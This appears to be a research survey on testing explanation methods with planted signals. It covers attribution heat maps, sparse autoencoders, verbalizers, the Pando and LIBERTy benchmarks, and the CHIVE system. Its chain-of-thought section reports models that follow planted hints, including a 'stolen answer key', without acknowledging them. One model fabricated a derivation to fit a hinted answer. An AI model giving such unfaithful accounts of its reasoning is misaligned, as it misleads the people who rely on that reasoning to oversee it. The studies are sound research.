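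In the example, the head and body must together get at least 10 − ε. The full image scores 8, so the marker can get at most ε − 2. The marker alone scores 2, so it must also get at least 2 − ε. Both conditions hold only if ε is at least 2, and at ε = 2 the marker gets exactly 0. The head and body can then share the 8 in any way that gives each at least 3, so an extra rule is needed to choose one explanation.

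For their main test, Nagarajan and colleagues put a red marker on every dog photograph, 30% of cat photographs and no bird photographs, and trained two networks on the three classes. They then explained the "cat" score. The marker raised this score when little of the cat was visible, possibly because it rules out a bird, but lowered it when most of the cat was visible.

For ResNet-50, the average credit per marker patch was 0.22 with Shapley values and 0.04 with the least core. For ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the averages were 0.42 and −0.22. The researchers kept only cat photographs in which the marker helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, the condition under which their theory predicts a gap. The results confirm the prediction for such photographs but do not show how common they are.

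The same pattern appeared in natural images selected in a similar way. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a nearly complete image lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still got a credit of 3.60 from Shapley values, compared with 0.85 from the least core. Over 354 such regions, the average credit for ResNet-50 was 2.34 with Shapley values and 1.26 with the least core. For randomly placed regions that affected the output but were not distractors, the least core gave slightly more credit than Shapley values did.

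A lower score for the marker is not necessarily a better explanation. A user can learn from it that the marker doesn't support the answer "cat" in the complete photograph. But an engineer looking for shortcuts wants to know whether the marker affects the output at all, and could miss this if the score is near zero. Nagarajan and colleagues present the least core as a complement to Shapley values, and suggest that a large gap between the two may be a sign of a shortcut.

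The least core is also hard to compute. An image divided into 64 patches has 2⁶⁴ possible groups of patches, so the experiments used a sample of 6,400, and related work suggests that sampling can make harmful features harder to identify. The experiments did not include networks trained on a set with the marker balanced across the classes, so they do not show whether a least-core score, or its gap from the Shapley value, would differ for a marker that did not help predict the class.

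## Tests of language models' stated reasons and of tools that read activations

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people often read the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and estimated that about 22% rely on the chain to explain the model's internal reasoning. Researchers can test such explanations with planted features, just as they test heat maps.

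### Cues planted in prompts

A spurious feature can be planted in the prompt instead of the training data. Prompts often begin with a few worked examples, and in 2023 Miles Turpin and others reordered the answer options in such examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as A. According to Barez and colleagues, two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose that letter on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they gave detailed arguments for that answer.

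Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models describe the influence of a cue that changes their answer. One question asks which culture people used to call the temple-mound builders, and a model normally gives the correct answer, Mississippian. The researchers add a cue to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, and keep the question only if the model switches to Hohokam. This checks that the model relied on the cue, so a model isn't penalized for leaving out a cue it ignored. Another language model then judges whether the response describes the cue's influence. The response has to indicate that the model would otherwise have answered differently, so repeating the professor's opinion isn't enough.

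They tested three reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, and several ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence in 59% of the switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base model. The other two reasoning models scored 47% and 68%, and the best ordinary model scored 13%. The reasoning models also did better on a combined score that penalises both false mentions of a cue and omissions.

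The results depended heavily on the cue. In one version, black squares marked the correct options in the worked examples and a possibly wrong option in the real question. When the reasoning models followed the squares, they mentioned them in only 17% to 35% of their answers. In another version, the user asked "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. The models hardly ever gave the user's doubt as their reason for changing the answer.

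Some of the omissions may be correct, because a few of the switches may have had nothing to do with the cue. The models changed about 1% to 5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, such as randomness, while the cues typically changed 10% to 30%.

Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models do worse because of how developers train them. A reward model often scores the whole response, including the reasoning, and it may give a confident argument a higher score than an admission that a professor's opinion determined the answer. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect, since they had no access to the developers' reward models.

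### Newer results with planted cues

Another 2025 study, led by Yanda Chen, gave two reasoning models hints that pointed to an answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also describe a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out a derivation ending in 4. An analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit.

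Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the Chen study with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the hints were pieces of text, and these changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 of 29,880 runs (34%). The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (70%), so the model followed a hint without acknowledging it in about a tenth of all these runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

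The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A, with no worked examples to suggest a pattern. It changed 186 of 5,976 answers, about 3%, no more than the random changes Chua and Evans found in their models.

Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second searched the reasoning for keywords, such as "professor", accepted any match, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models.

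| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer earlier | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

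The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of the cases the judge didn't find that their reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The rate at which models admit to using a cue therefore means little without the scoring rule. Different scoring rules also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here and 39% in the Chen study. Young points to this study's broader definition of acknowledgement, its more explicit hints and possible updates to the model.

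A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

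In these tests the cue is part of the question, but models that work as agents also read emails, notes and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as an email search. Some versions of the text summarised the preference, and others contained only material from which the model had to infer it.

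Their main measure combines two rates:

unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − R)

Here F is the share of answers that match the preference, and R is the share of those matching answers for which the reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer. If half of the answers match and the reasoning records the decision for 60% of those matches, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Across the 15 models, F was between 0.43 and 0.58, depending on how the cue arrived. On every model, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when the model had to infer the preference. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Instructing the models to say where their information came from narrowed this gap on seven models, but on four of those the main reason was that unrecorded adoption became more common for user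 messages.

This test is weaker evidence of reliance than the switching test. Gema and colleagues left out questions on which a model took a firm position without a cue, but they presented each remaining question with cues for both sides. A model that took the same side whichever cue it received would match half of the cues without relying on them.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a cue and still be faithful, because any short text leaves out most of a network's computation. They gave hints to three small models and confirmed that when a hint changed an answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those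 answers. They also separated the effect of a hint that passes through the written reasoning from the effect that bypasses it, and found that reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

Drawing more responses to the same question sometimes produced a mention of the cue. When Gemma 3 4B gave 16 responses that followed the professor's hint, at least one mentioned it about 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the other responses were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the figure could be high even if mentions were rare. If each response had a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention 81% of the time, but someone who read a single response would miss the cue 90% of the time. For black squares and for hints in tags, extra responses hardly raised the chance of a mention.

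They are right that an omission doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. A false argument that the Hohokam built temple mounds may still lead the model to its answer. But an engineer looking for shortcuts needs to know about the professor, so an explanation that omits the professor fails for that purpose, just as a false one does.

### Rules trained into the weights

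What a model learned in training is harder to find than a cue in a prompt, which anyone can read. If the model describes what it learned, a tool that reads activations may seem useful even though asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues built the *Pando* benchmark to tell these two sources of information apart. They trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules and controlled what each model learned to say about its rule.

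In one of the three scenarios, the model decides whether to buy a car. The prompt describes the car in ten fields: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The rule that sets the label is a random decision tree, a series of tests that ends in yes or no, and it uses one to four fields. For example, a rule might use condition and price to accept new cars under $60,000 and used cars under $45,000. The other eight fields would still appear in every prompt but have no effect on the label.

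The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 cars labelled by the rule. They varied the wording of the descriptions so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed format, and kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on new cars. Each model had one of three kinds of training:

- With no explanations, the training answers were just "yes" or "no".
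- With faithful explanations, each answer continued with the true reason, such as "because condition = New and price < 60,000".
- With distractor explanations, the answer was still correct, but the reason came from another random tree that shared no field with the true one, such as "because color = Black and mpg > 35".

They trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, kind of explanation and number of fields. The other scenarios were choosing a film and deciding whether to violate a policy.

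To audit a model, the researchers showed GPT-5.1 ten cars and the model's decision on each. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received one tool's output for the same ten cars. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 used it to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cars. The score is the share of those decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. To get the audited model's own reasons, the researchers started its reply with its decision and the word "because", and let it continue.

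The table gives the average accuracy over all three scenarios. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points in either direction. Relevance patching is a gradient method that changes the backward pass with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanations | Faithful | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's elicited reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
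| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Faithful reasons helped the most, while distractor reasons were slightly worse than no reasons. Relevance patching helped by about the same amount regardless of which reasons the model had learned to give. In the car scenario, without explanations, it raised accuracy from 74.4% to 80.6%. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

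Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the elicited reasons, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the reasons state the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. A test that lets the model explain itself freely can therefore make a good tool look useless, or give a tool credit for information that was available by asking.

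Predicting decisions also requires knowing the thresholds, which are hard to recover from ten examples. A tree with four fields contains 15 tests, and every condition scored between 56% and 61% on such trees. Relevance patching had a clearer advantage when the researchers scored only whether GPT-5.1 had named the right fields. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed fields and false ones, from 61.6% to 78.4%. Distractor reasons lowered the score from 64.2% to 56.2%.

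One comparison makes the gain in accuracy look smaller. A simple program, using no tool and no language model, searched random decision trees for those that fitted the ten decisions and predicted by majority vote among them. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with distractor explanations, the latter almost as good as relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree, but its success suggests that the tool partly supplied information GPT-5.1 could have worked out from the ten decisions.

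### What the tools respond to

To find out why most tools helped so little, the researchers examined the scores each tool gave to five fields of the car, such as brand and colour, in 80 models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, and how much more depended on whether that model's rule used the field.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
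|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by how specific they are | 33% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens tended to give the same fields high scores whatever the model's rule was. For colour, the scores were higher in models that ignored colour, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to associations that Gemma had before they trained it. In their account, such tools mostly show how the network represents the description of the car, while gradients respond to what changes the decision.

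The network has to represent a car's colour to read the description, even if colour has no effect on the answer. A tool that reports colour may correctly describe what the activations contain and still mislead someone who wants to know what the decision depends on. The heat maps that highlighted a harmless watermark had a similar fault.

The result for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect which ones the researchers used. Google had trained them on Gemma before the model learned any of the rules, so they may have had no features for the new computation. The researchers mixed ordinary text into the model's training to preserve its original representations, but this didn't make the autoencoders more useful. They didn't test new autoencoders for each trained model, which might do better.

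An AI research agent also spent about 25 hours trying to improve the auditing procedure. It tested 78 versions and discarded more than 45 other ideas, but its best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark uses small models, clearly named fields and ten randomly chosen inputs. An auditor who could choose which cars to ask about might do much better, for example by changing one field at a time.

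### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Another way to test a tool is to see whether people can use it to remove a spurious feature from a classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession each predicted the label perfectly.

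The classifiers were linear models that read the activations of a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders split those activations into features. To rank the features, Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of switching each one off:

effect of a = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

where a is the feature's activation on the biography x, and m is the classifier's loss. Computing this exactly for every feature would take too long, so they approximated it by averaging gradients at ten points between the feature's real value and zero, much as Integrated Gradients does for pixels.

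They then read examples of text that activated each important feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to the profession. They judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant for Pythia, including ones that promoted feminine words in biographies of women, and 43 of 46 for Gemma. They set the irrelevant features to zero and finally retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies. They call the method SHIFT.

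The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often the output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender, where 50% is chance. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
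| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After retraining, the repaired classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so the people judging the features had identified ones that mattered. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. But in this experiment they had built the biased dataset and knew that gender was the signal to look for.

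Other researchers later repeated the Pythia experiment and argued that the biographies are too easy a test. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers. No information has passed between words at this stage, so features here can depend only on single words. Removing only the ten irrelevant features at this stage gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.5% and 76% for removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

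They also tried an approach without autoencoders. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on an early layer of Pythia. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With another language model, a classifier that used only the model's initial word representations reached 92.7%.

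These results don't show that SHIFT fails, and the critics don't claim they do. Someone has to suspect gender before deleting gendered words, whereas a person inspecting features might notice a signal that nobody had suspected. But success on this dataset can't show that sparse autoencoders capture anything beyond the presence of particular words. A harder test would use a spurious feature that can't be detected with a short list of words. For example, a model that scores answers might reward agreement with the user when it should reward correctness.

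### Descriptions of activations in words

Reading examples for dozens of features is slow, so some researchers give the activations to a second language model, called the verbalizer, and ask it to describe them. For example, the verbalizer might receive the activations that a target model produced while processing text about a country, and be asked to name the country's currency. A correct answer looks like evidence that the verbalizer can extract information from the target model's activations.

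In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations were necessary to answer six sets of questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The questions covered topics such as currencies, foods and athletes. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, without any activations.

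| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, which trains the verbalizer to read activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, which inserts one activation without training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The model that saw only the text did at least as well on average as either verbalizer. These questions therefore can't show whether a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model that isn't already in the text.

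A verbalizer could even succeed by recovering the text. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the target model's activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method scored 0.82 on questions about currencies, compared with 0.79 for LIT. It scored close to LIT or better on most of the other question sets, but worse on those about athletes.

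They then made the two models differ in what they knew. The descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge rather than the target's. When the verbalizer knew something that the target did not, it tended to answer as if the target knew it too.

Both problems could give someone auditing the papers classifier a convincing but wrong explanation. A verbalizer might report a banner because the activations encode its presence, even if the classifier does not use banners. It might also report a tool because it has learned elsewhere that useful tools attract citations. Random rules like those in *Pando* would help expose the second error, since a verbalizer could not have learned them from its own training data.

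## Whether results on planted signals carry over to natural data

Most people who use explanation methods work with data in which nobody has planted anything. Planted tests help them only if the results carry over, and the argument that they do has three premises:

1. The designer knows the rule that sets the labels.
2. The trained model relies on the planted feature.
3. Planted features resemble natural ones in every way that matters to an explanation method.

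If all three are true, a method's score on planted features should predict how well it will do on natural ones.

A designer knows the whole label rule only if she invents all the data. If she adds a watermark to real photographs, she knows how the watermark relates to the label, but the photographs may contain other correlations that she hasn't noticed. For example, researchers use the hair colours in CelebA to study reliance on gender. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that models may also associate brown skin with brown hair. A test that counts only gender cues as correct would give a heat map a lower score for highlighting skin, even if the model did rely on skin colour.

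It is much easier to check whether a model relies on a planted feature than whether that feature resembles natural ones, because the designer can add or remove the planted feature and rerun the model. In *LIBERTy*, a benchmark of synthetic texts, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that the process generating the data doesn't have to match the real world. A good explanation method should report whatever the model learned, including an invented rule.

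An explanation method's error about a model trained on synthetic data is a fair mark against it, but success on that model doesn't show that the method will be right about others. Deconvolution, for instance, tracked what models had learned about lightness but hardly distinguished a watermark that was a shortcut from a harmless one.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

When a planted feature is easy to find, failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose half of all explanation methods work on natural data. A method that works passes a certain planted test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 60% of the time because the planted feature is easy to find. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

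Someone defending a method that failed can dispute the assumption that working methods pass 90% of the time. A network may not form a clear internal representation of a simple planted rule but may form a clear one of something richer, such as deceiving a user. A tool that reads internal representations could then fail on the simple rule and still work where people need it. If working methods passed only 65% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the method works only to 47%, but a pass would raise it only to 52%. Anyone who uses this defence therefore has to accept that passing is also much weaker evidence that a method works.

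Passing a planted-signal test is also open to doubt as evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that success on a substitute task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations of the success that would fail on the real task. An edge detector that used no information about the model assigned as much importance to a watermark as most attribution methods did, and deleting gendered words repaired a profession classifier about as well as editing its sparse autoencoder features.

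Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a similar problem with interpreting a single neuron. They imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors, and a neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word. On sentences like those in the training data, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit equally well, although only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Distinguishing them requires sentences with only one of the two properties, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

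### Running the method on a random network

Running the same method on an untrained network can rule out some apparent successes that don't depend on what a network has learned. This check doesn't require a known label rule, so it also works on natural data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. Explanation methods can produce similar false findings. The paper cites evidence that heat maps can still look plausible for networks with randomised parameters, and that sparse autoencoders can find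 apparently meaningful features in random language models.

They propose a statistical test. The researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B networks with the same design but random parameters. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

One experiment tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. The probes used BERT's activations to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of BERT. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive sentences.

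Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed the test in BERT's middle layers. In another language model, Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised the later layers. Probes that predicted a named place's location did better on the trained model's final layers than on those of the randomised versions.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The sentiment result may therefore partly reflect the small number of random networks, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

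Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting such false findings "a very low bar". A heat map could change completely when someone randomises the network, yet still highlight every watermark in trained networks, even those that don't use the watermark. To detect that fault, a researcher has to compare two trained networks that rely on the watermark to different degrees, as Clark and colleagues did with their balanced set.

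### Spurious features already in ImageNet

Moayeri and colleagues looked for spurious features already present in ImageNet. They used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the units of such networks tend to respond to patterns people can recognise. For each of the 1,000 classes, they selected the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score.

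People then looked at the five images in the class that activated each unit most, along with heat maps and altered versions that exaggerated the pattern. They judged whether the unit responded to the object itself or to something else. They judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and unit spurious, spread over 357 classes. The spurious cues included human hands and, for otters, rippling water.

To find images with and without these cues, Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images in each class by

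spuriosity = average of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

where the average is over the units judged spurious for that class. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class. All 89 models they tested did worse overall on the low-ranked images. The classes with large gaps were much the same from model to model, which suggests that the training data influenced these weaknesses more than the training method did.

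Whether one of these natural cues is spurious can depend on the class, whereas a typical planted watermark is spurious for every class and has no meaning of its own. A unit that responds to flowers detects part of the object for the class "daisy" but a spurious cue for the class "monarch butterfly". Water is a spurious cue for otters and a genuine one for lakeshores. In some classes, models did worse when the spurious cue was present, because the cue was more strongly associated with another class.

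However, the rankings can't replace planted tests. An otter on land may also be further from the camera or in an unusual pose, so the lower accuracy may not be due to the missing water. The annotators also relied partly on heat maps to decide what each unit detects, so using their judgements to test heat maps would be partly circular.

### Confirming natural shortcuts by editing text

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, tests reliance on natural features more directly. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains "never". UNMASK runs the programs on the whole dataset and keeps the patterns whose association with a label in one part of the data also holds in a separate part.

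After an initial screen, GPT-4o edits some examples to remove each remaining pattern, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label is still correct. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the label was still correct in 94.

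The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the criterion for using this pattern.

For sentiment classification, the system tested 13 words or patterns strongly associated with praise or criticism and found that BERT used none of them as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. BERT may still rely on sentiment words. An edit that has to keep a review negative will often replace one critical word with another, so the test can show only whether BERT depends on the particular wording.

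They used the confirmed shortcuts to retrain classifiers, but the shortcuts could also be used to test explanation methods. For example, BERT uses three contradiction patterns that RoBERTa does not, so a good attribution method should assign them more importance in BERT than in RoBERTa. This would be a natural-data counterpart of comparing models trained on correlated and balanced watermarks, except that BERT and RoBERTa also differ in other ways.

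UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most patterns of topic or style. An edit may also change other things, and the system often removes several patterns together when they occur in the same example. The measured change is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

### Two benchmarks that rank methods differently

Benchmarks made of paired texts let researchers compare whole families of explanation methods. Abraham and D'Oosterlinck (2022), in *CEBaB*, treat an explanation as an estimate of how much a concept affects a model's output. They take the true effect of, say, worse service in a restaurant review to be

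effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

where f gives the model's probability for each star rating and a person wrote the edited review. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing the edit.

In CEBaB, the person who edits a review to change how it describes the service also decides what else should change. Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy to succeed CEBaB, and they removed this decision by writing down the process that produces the texts. In one of their three datasets, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence how qualified the applicant is. To change the gender, they set it to a new value, recompute everything that depends on it with the same random noise, and have GPT-4o write a new personal statement that keeps the same outline and background details about the writer.

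They tested eight methods on five models. The table gives average results for four of the methods. Error distance measures how far the estimated effects are from the true ones. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a label's probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
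| Find similar texts, using a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find texts with similar concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Have a language model write the edited text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (one dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The first two methods search for existing texts that have the changed concept, and compare the model's outputs. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) had found the opposite ranking on CEBaB, where texts written by a language model gave better explanations than matching.

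Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit short reviews much as people do, and so scored well on CEBaB for imitating human editors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. LIBERTy's texts also average over 300 words, and the matching methods could search texts from the same process as the test examples.

The comparison may also slightly understate what language models can do. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts and report that the best one explained which concepts could change as a result of the edit. In their table, however, a prompt that told the model to keep all other concepts fixed did slightly better, with an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. Both scores are well below that of the best matching method.

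Both benchmarks plausibly measure faithfulness, yet someone who used one to choose a method would have chosen badly for the other. The best method can also differ between natural datasets. When Ravuru and Srivastava compared ways to remove shortcuts, the best method for sentence pairs was among the weaker ones for toxic comments. A poor match between two tests therefore doesn't always result from planting the signal.

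### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study behaviour that nobody planted. They judge an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, which is how much it helps someone predict what a model would do if the input were different. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in a language model's responses and looks for the cause by editing the prompt.

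In one example, a function called randomNum has two inputs named "max" and "min". When a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain the code, it said in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

CHIVE works in four steps:

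- It collects 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
- Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
- An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses after each edit, and uses the same question to measure how often the behaviour occurs.
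- A language model judges how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat the proposed causes as correct, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. With 30 responses before and after an edit, chance alone would almost never produce a 50-point change.

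For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims about edits. The researchers balanced true and false claims and removed those with vague causes, results that didn't recur, or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims.

The test of a tool used another language model as a predictor, which received a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The predictor could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the most active features. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

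| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of requests didn't help, and neither did having a language model tune the prompts and settings overnight. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of claims before filtering.

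### Why the tools added nothing

The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that an edit would change, but not the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three. It contained weaker hints of a link for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims where the edit had no effect. Most of the useful hints were already apparent from the conversation.

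The autoencoder's descriptions did influence the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter.

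In another case, Gemma recommended building a chatbot on a program that can't write text. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that write text from those that don't. The predictor correctly inferred that a reminder about what chatbots do wouldn't help.

Overall, the autoencoder made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

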